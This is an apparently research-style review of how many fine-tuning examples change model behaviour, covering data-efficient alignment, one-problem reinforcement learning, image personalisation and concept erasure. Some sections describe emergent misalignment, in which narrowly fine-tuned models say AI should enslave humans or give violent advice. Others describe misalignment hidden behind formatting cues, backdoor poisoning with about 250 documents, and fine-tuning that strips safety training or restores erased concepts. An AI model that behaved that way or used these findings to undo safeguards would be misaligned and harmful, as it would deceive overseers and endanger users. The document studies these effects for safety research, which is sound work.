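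The comparison with Alpaca 65B shows the effect of the number of examples more clearly, because the team made Alpaca 65B by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on 52,000 examples. People tended to prefer LIMA. In separate tests on a smaller LLaMA, using up to sixteen times as many forum examples did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave the answers. Removing the filters for quality and style lowered the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA's thousand examples were therefore more useful than a thousand random ones, and choosing and writing them took considerable work.

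An even smaller addition, of 30 conversations, had a larger effect. The original 1,000 examples were all single exchanges, and LIMA's replies often went wrong in longer conversations. Adding the 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1% and reduced failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. These figures come from only ten test conversations, but the change is too large to be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues reasonably conclude that the ability came from pretraining, since 30 conversations could hardly have taught a model how to converse.

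### Reasoning from a thousand examples

In early 2025, two projects extended the argument from style to difficult mathematics. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. The model solved 50% of AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, and 57% when the team made it reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The increase amounts to two problems and didn't come from the training examples. *LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on AIME problems and 94.8% on MATH after fine-tuning on 817 examples, about 1% of the data used for the earlier fine-tuned models in its comparison.

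*LIMO* explains this with a version of the earlier hypothesis: if pretraining has supplied rich mathematical knowledge, a few hundred detailed solutions can show the model how to use it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the s1 model again, draws the stronger conclusion that the ability to reason is latent in the pretrained weights. The s1 experiment alone can't establish this, because its starting model had already been post-trained. The experiment shows that 1,000 more examples were enough for that model, but not how much the earlier post-training contributed.

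### Reasoning from one problem

Reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem seems able to teach a model even less. The problem that Wang and colleagues used for most of their analysis was to find the wind speed that would produce a given pressure on a sail. Before this training, their model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, already got nearly every step right and went wrong only in computing the cube root of 2,048 at the end. The official answer, 12.8, is itself slightly off, since 12.7 is closer. After the training, the model's score doubled on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

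Much of the gain had little to do with mathematics. The team repeated the training with other rewards, and also tried putting the problem in the prompt with a solution the model had written itself:

| Treatment of the model | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| The problem and a solution in the prompt, no training | 59.0% |
| Reward for giving the answer 4, which is wrong | 57.0% |
| Reward for any answer in the required format, right or wrong | 65.4% |
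| Reward for the official answer | 72.8% |

(The figure for the wrong answer is the best score at any point in training, so it is slightly flattering. The equivalent figure for the official answer is 74.8%.)

Rewarding the format alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement on this test, and two-thirds of the average improvement over six mathematics tests. Training for format taught the model to finish its responses as well as to put the answer in the right place. Before this training, the model repeated itself at the end of as many as 40% of its responses and often never reached a final answer. A second model that looked for a correct answer anywhere in the response found one just as rarely as the ordinary marking program did.

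This helps explain why the result is so uneven across models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which repeated itself in only about 2% of its responses, went from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the same problem, and its training was unstable. Training on all 1,209 problems instead of one did no better, reaching 43.2%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, putting the single problem in the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training, and reinforcement learning took it only a little further, to 79.2%.

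Format doesn't explain the whole gain. When Wang and colleagues used a simplified problem that asked only for the cube root of 2,048, the score rose no more than it had with the format reward. The full problem, which has several steps, added another seven points. If the model were learning only to finish its answers, the choice of problem should make little difference. *One Sample to Rule Them All* also found a difference between problems, with an artificial problem that combined several sciences working better than the single natural problems it tried.

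The gains might also reflect contamination. If the test problems were in the pretraining data, a little training might help the model recall their answers, raising its score without improving its reasoning. Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because they cover two years of the AIME competition, and the 2025 problems appeared after Qwen2.5-Math's release in 2024. Training on one problem raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 6.7% to 15.4% on the 2024 problems, but only from 4.6% to 7.1% on the 2025 ones. The larger model gained 11.7 points on the 2024 problems and 4.1 on the 2025 ones. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would a somewhat harder set of problems in 2025, which is plausible with only 30 problems a year, so the comparison is weak evidence of contamination.

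### Does performance level off?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, had already challenged the idea that a small number of examples is enough. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Mistral models on 100 to 10,000 examples, depending on the data available, in mathematics, programming, following instructions, and questions that take two steps to answer. Scores kept rising with the number of examples, roughly as a power law:

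P ∝ D^(1/b)

P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant that depends on the model and task. If b were 4, each tenfold increase in examples would multiply the score by about 1.8, so a model that scored 20% after 100 examples would score about 36% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. The law must eventually fail because no score can exceed 100%. Where the law holds, the curve has no sudden jump, so the number of examples needed to unlock an ability depends on what score we count as unlocked.

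The team also trained Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with a copy trained on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of new mathematics problems, and the mathematics-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses to those problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's responses 84.4% of the time and the other model's 0.24%. This casts doubt on preference tests as a measure of ability, including the ones Zhou and colleagues relied on, because judges can prefer a pleasant, well-organised answer even when it is wrong.

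Both sides agree that models need few examples to learn style. Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes and found that formatting errors had largely stopped falling after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but errors of reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the data grew. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification, because later training also improves what a model can do. To check for contamination, they repeated the mathematics test with GSM1k, a private set of newer problems, and saw a similar improvement.

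However, Raghavendra and colleagues' curves don't show that the extra examples were necessary. The team trained for three epochs at every dataset size, so training on 10,000 examples took a hundred times as many gradient steps as training on 100. Some of the improvement they attribute to more data may have come from the extra steps, and results from Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repeating a smaller set might have worked equally well.

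A slowly rising curve also doesn't prove that the examples taught the model something new. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred demonstrations to unlock MMLU performance in a model that had the ability by construction. The supporters' evidence can mislead too, because a few examples can produce a large gain by fixing how a model presents its answers, as the experiment with one problem shows. Both camps have also used "superficial" loosely. Vergara-Browne and colleagues observe that some supporters mean that few examples are needed, others that few parameters change, and others that a good prompt is enough. When they measured task complexity, they found that pretrained models could already reach strong performance and that post-training greatly reduced the information needed to reach it.

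One experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues did clearly teach a model new facts. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. They then asked questions that required a further step, such as naming the father of the singer with the most-streamed song of 2023. The model answered 37% correctly. A copy that had first practised two-step questions about older facts answered 55% correctly, so the practice made the same 100 examples more useful.

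## When does a small, narrow dataset change behaviour far outside it?

Fine-tuning a chat model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly on questions that have nothing to do with the training data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Most experiments since its discovery in early 2025 have used 4,000 to 6,000 bad examples, whereas ten examples can break down a model's refusals. Researchers mostly wanted to demonstrate or explain the effect, so they rarely looked for the smallest dataset that produces it. The evidence on how many examples are needed comes mainly from models saved partway through training and from mixtures of good and bad data.

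### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered only with code that had a security flaw and no warning to the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks. It also told people that AI should enslave humans, and it gave violent or illegal advice in reply to harmless questions.

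To measure this, the team asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. The team discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after the training and never before it. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while some weaker models hardly changed.

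This broad misalignment is different from the loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused harmful requests, and models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce it either. On the eight questions, the same insecure code also had no such effect when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content.

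Training on other kinds of bad answer has the same effect, often more strongly. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports to build "model organisms", small models that show the effect clearly enough to study. A model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and 99% of its answers were coherent. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the eight made it broadly misaligned, more so than training it on insecure code did. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones.

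### The rate depends on the questions

Betley and colleagues chose their eight questions because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, reports that after fine-tuning on two odd but harmless datasets, 4.5% and 5.9% of coherent answers to the eight questions counted as misaligned. Another team had measured 4.0% after training on insecure code. A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that the bad content of the examples caused the change.

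A single misbehaviour rate can also hide which kinds of misbehaviour changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models, each fine-tuned on thirteen datasets, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out items on the same subject as the training data and tracked refusals and general ability separately. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways.

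### How many examples before the change appears?

Schreiber and Goldstein provide the nearest thing to a dose-response curve. They trained twelve open models on 5,400 pieces of insecure code, in batches of 128 and in a single pass, and tested copies saved along the way. Because no example came up twice, the number of steps also gives the number of distinct examples. They compared each copy with one trained on secure code for equally long, and looked for the last point at which the two did not differ significantly in alignment. They ran every model twice, and seven runs ended in misalignment:

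| Model | Examples seen at the last safe point | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 1,024 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 1,024 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 3,072 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 1,536 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, one run of two | 3,584 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, one run of two | 4,096 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, one run of two | 4,608 | 98% |

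In these models, the change appeared somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 examples, after they had learned most of the narrow task. The other seven models showed no consistent effect. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest, became misaligned in both runs. More examples again meant more training steps, so the counts may partly reflect longer training.

Betley and colleagues saw an earlier split in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, where copies trained on insecure code began to differ from copies trained on secure code in their preference for misaligned answers after about 40 of just over 300 training steps. If the run was a single pass through the data, those 40 steps covered some 700 or 800 examples. However, this measure picks up small shifts in probability that might not yet show in what the model writes.

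The two teams disagree about whether stopping training early is a remedy. Betley and colleagues doubt it, because their model kept improving at the coding task after the split. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of their seven misaligned runs, stopping in time avoided the effect and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. Early stopping worked much less well with reckless medical advice, which misaligned all twelve models. On average, this happened when they had learned only 39% of the task. Part of that difference comes from the test, which includes questions about human safety similar to the medical training data.

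Training for longer than one pass has given mixed results. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that the model's preference for misaligned answers levelled off. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), suppressing the internal features linked to misalignment worked for one pass, but the misalignment came back with further training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning schedule and found no strong case of a model that stayed better aligned while fitting the narrow data equally well.

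The content of the examples can matter far more than their number. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, each harmless by itself, plus 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the same unusual formatting as the 90, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned. Betley and colleagues also used 14,927 number sequences from a model that had been instructed to be evil. These caused misalignment too, most strongly when the test questions resembled the training data in format. Nobody established that either dataset was as small as it could be, but a biographical fact clearly contains more information about a character than a row of numbers does.

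Variety in subject matter seems to matter less than variety in the kind of request. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made twelve datasets of 4,100 prompts each by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). A model trained on bad tutoring in one subject also tutored badly in the others, but the effect was usually weaker when the task changed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that recasting the same content from requests for advice into coding tasks, or the reverse, sharply cut the misalignment rate.

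### Mixing good examples with bad

Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share with wrong answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500 examples) were subtly wrong. With code it took 75% (4,500 examples), and even then the effect was mild. An internal feature that the team connects with misalignment became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data (300 examples) was bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment.

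Lower shares of bad data have measurably increased narrower kinds of misbehaviour. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that models became more dishonest when 1% of the answers in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset were bad. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), reducing the share of bad data reduces the problem's severity roughly in proportion but does not eliminate the problem.

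A mixture can also hide the misalignment from the usual tests. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the eight questions in two ways, plainly and with an instruction to format the answer like code:

| Share of insecure code | Model | Plain questions | Questions with a coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
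| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Mixing in one ordinary conversation for every nine pieces of insecure code was enough to make the models look aligned on questions without the coding cue. With the cue, some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the data was insecure code. A threshold such as OpenAI's 75% may therefore be the share of bad data at which misalignment shows without a cue, and a much smaller share could be enough to cause it.

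### How many good examples reverse it?

Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then trained it further on good answers. Thirty-five steps on secure code, in batches of four, reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and the same number of steps on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. Thirty-five batches of four is 140 examples, although the paper gives the figure as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Reversing the misalignment therefore took very roughly one good example for every fifty bad ones.

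The recovery was incomplete after 180 steps, when some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level on a wider set of tests. The model retrained on good health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from another subject mainly suppress the broad misbehaviour and leave more of the original training in place.

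Later work supports the finding that misalignment can be reversed, but not always that a few examples are enough. Askin and colleagues found that good answers from almost any of their twelve datasets reduced misalignment to nearly zero, whichever dataset had caused it, but they did not look for the smallest number needed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first seemed to find an even faster recovery. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 risky answers about personal finance and then on safe answers to the same questions. Misalignment dropped steeply within 40 safe examples, and a second round of risky answers did not bring it back.

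Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky answers could misalign the model again. The model may have been responding partly to the length of the answers and not only to the quality of the advice. This doesn't refute the OpenAI result, which involves a different model and different data, but any count of the good examples needed for recovery should also be checked for the effect of answer length.

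Dubiński and colleagues used a coding cue to test whether misalignment had been reversed. They trained misaligned copies of GPT-4o on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. After 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. When the cue was added, it gave them 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it. That rate is low, but the original model's was zero, and the 10,000 good examples outnumbered the bad ones that had caused the misalignment.

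### Does the number matter, or the share?

Adding more good data can protect a model if the effect of bad data depends on its share of the training data, but not if it depends on the absolute number of bad examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this for backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

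The amount of clean training data made almost no difference to whether the backdoor worked. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not reliably at any size with 100. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and it hardly changed when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. In a separate pretraining experiment, the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, perhaps because it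 then trained on them in fewer steps. Training on clean data after the poisoning gradually weakened a backdoor, unlike mixing clean data in with the poisoned examples.

These results seem to contradict the OpenAI mixtures, where adding good answers did prevent misalignment. The most likely explanation is that good data helps only when learning the bad behaviour would make the model worse at predicting the good data. Clean documents never contain the trigger, so a model can learn the backdoor and still predict them just as well. In the OpenAI mixtures, good and bad answers followed the same kinds of question, with no cue to distinguish them, so learning to give bad answers made the model worse at predicting the good ones. Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures also fit this explanation, because their model could distinguish code from conversation and learned to behave well in one and badly in the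 other.

On this view, the share of bad examples determines the model's default behaviour, and their number determines whether it learns a bad behaviour tied to a cue. The OpenAI experiment can't confirm this because it fixed the total at 6,000 examples, so the number and the share always changed together. Keeping 1,500 wrong health answers and varying the number of right ones could separate the two. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether behaviours more complex than gibberish or compliance would need more poisoned examples.

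### Why a broad change may need more examples than losing refusals

Examples that remove refusals demonstrate the behaviour being tested, whereas examples of insecure code don't show a model recommending violence. A model could fit all 6,000 examples just by writing worse code, and the runs in which DeepSeek-V3.1 learned the coding task first suggest that large models begin by doing roughly that. The broad change is a side effect, so it needs enough training to build up.

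Wang and colleagues offer an explanation of why narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which responds to the speech of morally dubious characters in pretraining text, became more active in every misaligned model. Artificially strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns many personas in pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens a malicious persona because it makes those answers more probable. The persona's other behaviours would then become more likely too.

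Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and linked them to web pages about villains and domination. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. But one shared persona can't fully explain emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports an experiment on two copies of one model, the first trained on insecure code and the second on bad medical advice. When the internal direction associated with misalignment in the first copy was removed from the second, the second became more misaligned.

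If the persona account is broadly right, the number of examples needed should depend on how strongly each one points to a bad character. Insecure code is weak evidence, since careless programmers write it too. Harmful medical advice is stronger evidence, which fits the fact that it took effect earlier in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs. 90 facts about Hitler leave little doubt about who is speaking. A broad change may therefore need only dozens of examples if they identify the persona clearly enough.

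The size of the effect also differs greatly. Ten harmful examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly 90% of harmful requests, while 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o give misaligned answers 20% of the time, on questions chosen to show the effect. Because 20% is below the 80% threshold used earlier for refusals, applying that threshold here would give no count of the examples needed for broad misalignment.

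## How many examples do image, speech, video, robot and biological models need?

In August 2022, more than a year before the ten-example result for chat models, two teams published methods for adding a new subject to an image generator using three to five photographs. Textual Inversion trains a single vector and leaves the model unchanged, while DreamBooth trains the whole model.

### One new word for a frozen model

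Both methods start from a text-to-image diffusion model, which learns to predict the random noise added to captioned images during training. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt. As in a language model, the prompt enters the model as one vector per token.

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, added a single new entry to the model's table of word vectors. Their method, Textual Inversion, works like this:

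1. Choose a made-up word, S*, and start it with the vector of an ordinary word for that kind of thing, such as "sculpture".
2. Take one of the photographs, add noise to a compressed version of it, and give it a neutral caption such as "A photo of S*".
3. Let the model predict the noise, and measure the squared error.
4. Trace the error back through the frozen model and adjust only the vector for S*.
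5. Repeat for 5,000 steps.

In symbols, the method looks for the vector v that minimises the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y))‖²

Here ε is the noise, z_t is the compressed image with noise of level t added, c(y) is the encoded caption containing v, and ε_θ is the model's prediction. Training took about two hours on two graphics processors. With a batch size of four, the model processed at least 20,000 noisy images, so each of five photographs appeared at least 4,000 times.

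The new word then works in ordinary sentences, such as "an oil painting of S*". It can also stand for an artist's style. The team used a small, deliberately varied set of pictures to learn a replacement for the word "doctor", and prompts using the new word produced images of doctors with a wider range of apparent genders and ethnicities. The method captures the gist of an object better than its exact shape. For many of the published pictures, the team chose the best of 16 attempts.

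Gal and colleagues tried between 1 and 25 photographs of one headless sculpture and got the best results with about five. Larger sets barely improved the likeness and moved the vector further from those of real words, which made the model follow the rest of the prompt less well. Using two or three vectors for one object also made the model follow the prompt less well. They varied the number of photographs for only one object, so five is a rough guide.

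### Training the whole model on a few photographs

In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) instead fine-tuned every layer of the model. They captioned each photograph with a rare token and the name of the subject's class, for example "a [V] dog". The class name lets the model use what it learned about dogs in pretraining, so it can generate an image of this dog from behind even if every photograph shows the dog from the front.

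DreamBooth measured likeness with DINO, an image-recognition model that gives more similar pictures a higher score. Two real photographs of the same subject scored 0.774 on average. In a test on five subjects, DreamBooth's images scored 0.744 with the correct class name, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. Labelling a backpack as a "can" sometimes produced cylindrical backpacks.

Fine-tuning every layer on so few pictures causes two problems. The model starts to forget other members of the class, so that "a dog" comes to mean this dog. It also overfits, repeating the poses and backgrounds in the photographs. DreamBooth counters both with a prior-preservation loss. Before fine-tuning, the original model generates about 1,000 pictures of the class from a prompt such as "a dog", and training then uses these alongside the photographs:

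loss = (error on the photographs) + λ × (error on the generated pictures)

The number λ sets how much the second part counts, and the team used 1. A user has to supply three to five photographs, but the model trains on closer to 1,000 items, including generated ones that contain no information about the subject.

The team tested the extra loss on 15 subjects:

| Measure | Without prior preservation | With it |
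|---|---|---|
| Likeness to the subject | 0.712 | 0.684 |
| Resemblance of other members of the class to the subject | 0.664 | 0.493 |
| Variety among pictures of the subject | 0.371 | 0.391 |

Prior preservation reduced likeness, but the other two rows show that it didn't make the model worse overall, since without it the model turned every dog into the same dog.

The loss reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it. When a prompt described a setting like the one in the photographs, the model could still produce near-copies of those photographs. In other failures, a backpack changed colour to match its background, and the model could not draw an unusual setting such as the International Space Station.

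DreamBooth copied subjects more faithfully than Textual Inversion. When both used Stable Diffusion, an open image model, DreamBooth scored 0.668 for likeness and Textual Inversion scored 0.569. People shown one picture from each preferred DreamBooth's likeness 68% of the time and Textual Inversion's 22%. They also thought DreamBooth followed the prompt better.

Ruiz and colleagues measured something close to a dose-response curve for two subjects, a corgi and an unusual backpack, with a separate model for each number of photographs:

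| Subject | 1 photo | 2 photos | 3 photos | 4 photos | 5 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.798 | 0.851 | 0.871 | 0.876 | 0.864 |
| Backpack | 0.494 | 0.515 | 0.596 | 0.604 | 0.597 |

A fixed target score is not a fair way to compare the dog and the backpack. The dog reaches 0.85 with two photographs, and the backpack doesn't reach it with any number tested. But the dog's score with one photograph is already above the average for pairs of real photographs, so pictures of this dog probably resemble each other unusually closely. It is safer to compare how much each score rises as photographs are added. Going from one photograph to four added 0.078 for the dog and 0.110 for the backpack, which fits the team's view that rarer subjects need more pictures. The small drops at five photographs could easily be chance, since there was only one model per point.

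### From ten images to one

Earlier image generators also adapted to small datasets. Many were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce a picture in a single pass. In 2021, Ojha and colleagues used ten images to adapt a GAN to a new kind of picture, for example turning a generator of photographic faces into one of sketches. To stop the model from just reproducing the ten images, they trained it to keep the similarities and differences among its original outputs. Their method did not need to preserve one particular subject. Ruiz and colleagues note that a method for learning one person's face with a GAN took around 100 photographs.

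*DreamTuner* (2023) works from a single image of the subject. It uses an encoder, a network that turns the image into information the generator can use, and then a few steps of fine-tuning to improve the likeness. Like DreamBooth, it adds generated pictures of the same class as the subject to the training data.

More recent methods differ on whether to train on each subject at all. *Per-Query Visual Concept Learning* (2025) keeps this training and improves it by matching features of a generated picture with those of a reference picture. It reports that fine-tuning usually gives a better likeness, but that prompt-following and variety get worse as training goes on. *Finetuning-Free Personalization of Text to Image Generation via Hypernetworks* (2025) uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs settings for another network, to avoid a separate training run for each subject, which often takes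 three to five minutes on a powerful processor. *Zero-Shot Personalization of Objects via Textual Inversion* (Roy, Suin and Chellappa, 2026) trains a network to predict in one pass the word vector that Textual Inversion would otherwise have to search for, so it needs no training on the new object.

Gal and colleagues suggested an encoder that predicts a subject's vector directly in 2022, but warned that it would probably need web-scale training data to handle as wide a range of subjects. The newer methods move most of the work into earlier training on other subjects, so they don't show that image models have become easier to train on one picture. When a network predicts a subject's vector directly, it isn't trained on that subject, so examples-to-unlock, in the sense used for DreamBooth, doesn't apply.

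### When an erased concept comes back

Developers sometimes want an image model to stop generating a subject, such as a real person's face, a copyrighted character or nudity. Training a new model without those pictures would be expensive, so they change the existing model's weights, which researchers call concept erasure.

*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) used DreamBooth to retrain models on concepts that had been erased from them. The models could produce the concepts again, and the paper concludes that erasure tends to suppress a concept while leaving much of the model's knowledge of it intact. That may be true, but this test alone can't establish it. DreamBooth can teach a model to depict a particular dog it has never seen, so the models may have learned the erased concepts afresh. Training on pictures that don't contain the concept is a better test.

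Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, ran that test with seven erasure methods. In one experiment, they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities, and then asked for the erased ones. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on other objects. The table gives the percentage of test pictures in which an image-recognition model identified the erased subject:

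| Erasure method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |

The fine-tuning pictures could not have taught the models a hundred faces that were not in them, so most of these models must have kept the information. A few of the figures are weak evidence of this because the erasure had barely worked, as with SalUn on objects. The "unrelated" pictures can also resemble the erased ones, since celebrity portraits have a lot in common.

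Erased subjects began to return after fairly little fine-tuning. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures started to bring them back. In a few cases, the erased subject appeared unprompted. One model that had lost the ability to draw cars drew one after fine-tuning when prompted for an aeroplane.

UCE's erasure was the most durable. UCE calculates a direct change to the weights that connect words with parts of the picture, so that a celebrity's name leads to a general idea such as "a celebrity". Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that this makes its erasure last better than that of methods that rely on further training. UCE works better on names than on broad categories. Its rate for violent and otherwise unsafe content was 64.9% even before fine-tuning, so there was little erasure to undo.

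The team also analysed a much simpler, linear diffusion model to see why unrelated training can reverse an erasure. If fine-tuning pushes the weights partly in the direction of the erased concept, some of the concept returns. For a model that has fully erased a concept, they prove that

(size of the push towards the erased concept) ≥ 2 × √(1 − α) × √γ

Here 1 − α is the share of noise in the training image, and γ is the smallest overlap between any direction of fine-tuning and the directions of the concept. Because of the square root, cutting γ to a quarter only halves the minimum push. A second bound shows that a small push can cause a large change in directions where the fine-tuning pictures vary little. But if even one direction of fine-tuning has no overlap with the concept, γ is zero and the first bound guarantees nothing. The proof therefore shows how a concept can return, but not how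 many pictures a real model would need.

### Four photographs of a dog

Newer work has reduced the number of unrelated pictures to DreamBooth's usual range. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, took image models from which guns had been erased and used DreamBooth to teach them a dog from four photographs. On their simplest test, the model erased with ESD produced guns at a rate of 2% before learning the dog and 24% afterwards. The rates for the other six erasure methods rose by 2 to 14 percentage points. UCE again had one of the smallest increases, from 8% to 10%.

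The choice of test matters here as much as the choice of judge did for chat models. The team also used two sets of prompts designed to get around erasure. The ESD model's success rate rose from 20% to 51% on one set but fell from 47% to 24% on the other. The type of fine-tuning mattered too. With LoRA on the same four photographs, the ESD model's rate on the simplest test reached only 6%.

Li and colleagues propose a more durable form of erasure. Diffusion models contain attention heads, small components that each combine information from different parts of the input. The team found that some heads change little during ordinary fine-tuning, and reasoned that an erasure stored in them would interfere with later training and be reversed. Their method therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and makes the erasure elsewhere. After training on the dog photographs, the rate was 6%, compared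 with 34% when the same method protected no heads.

But protecting 30 heads chosen at random, or the 30 least stable ones, left the rate at 4%, so most of the benefit on this test seems to come from protecting some heads, regardless of which ones. Choosing the stable heads did help against one set of evasive prompts, which succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 42% when random heads were protected and 38% when the least stable were. The team says its method, like others that edit a model's weights, offers no general guarantee against someone retraining the model directly on the erased concept.

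Behaviors learned in a model's original training can weaken in the same way. FLUX.1 [dev], an open image model, usually leaves out an artist's signature even when prompted to include one. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports that signatures appeared in 3% of its pictures before fine-tuning and 25% after, although the fine-tuning images contained no signatures or text.

### Ten prompts and a safety-tuned image model

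Fine-tuning can also remove safety training from an image model. Russinovich and colleagues, who removed chat models' refusals with one prompt, in the same work fine-tuned a safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 200 prompts, all from the category of sexual content. The model then produced harmful images for nearly 90% of new prompts in that category, up from 56%. They report a qualitatively similar effect with ten prompts.

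At the start, the safeguard was already failing on more than half of these prompts, so this was a much easier target than a chat model that refuses nearly everything. The same image classifier scored the pictures during training and measured the final result, so some of the rise could come from the model learning what that classifier counts as harmful. A second judge would have helped to check this.

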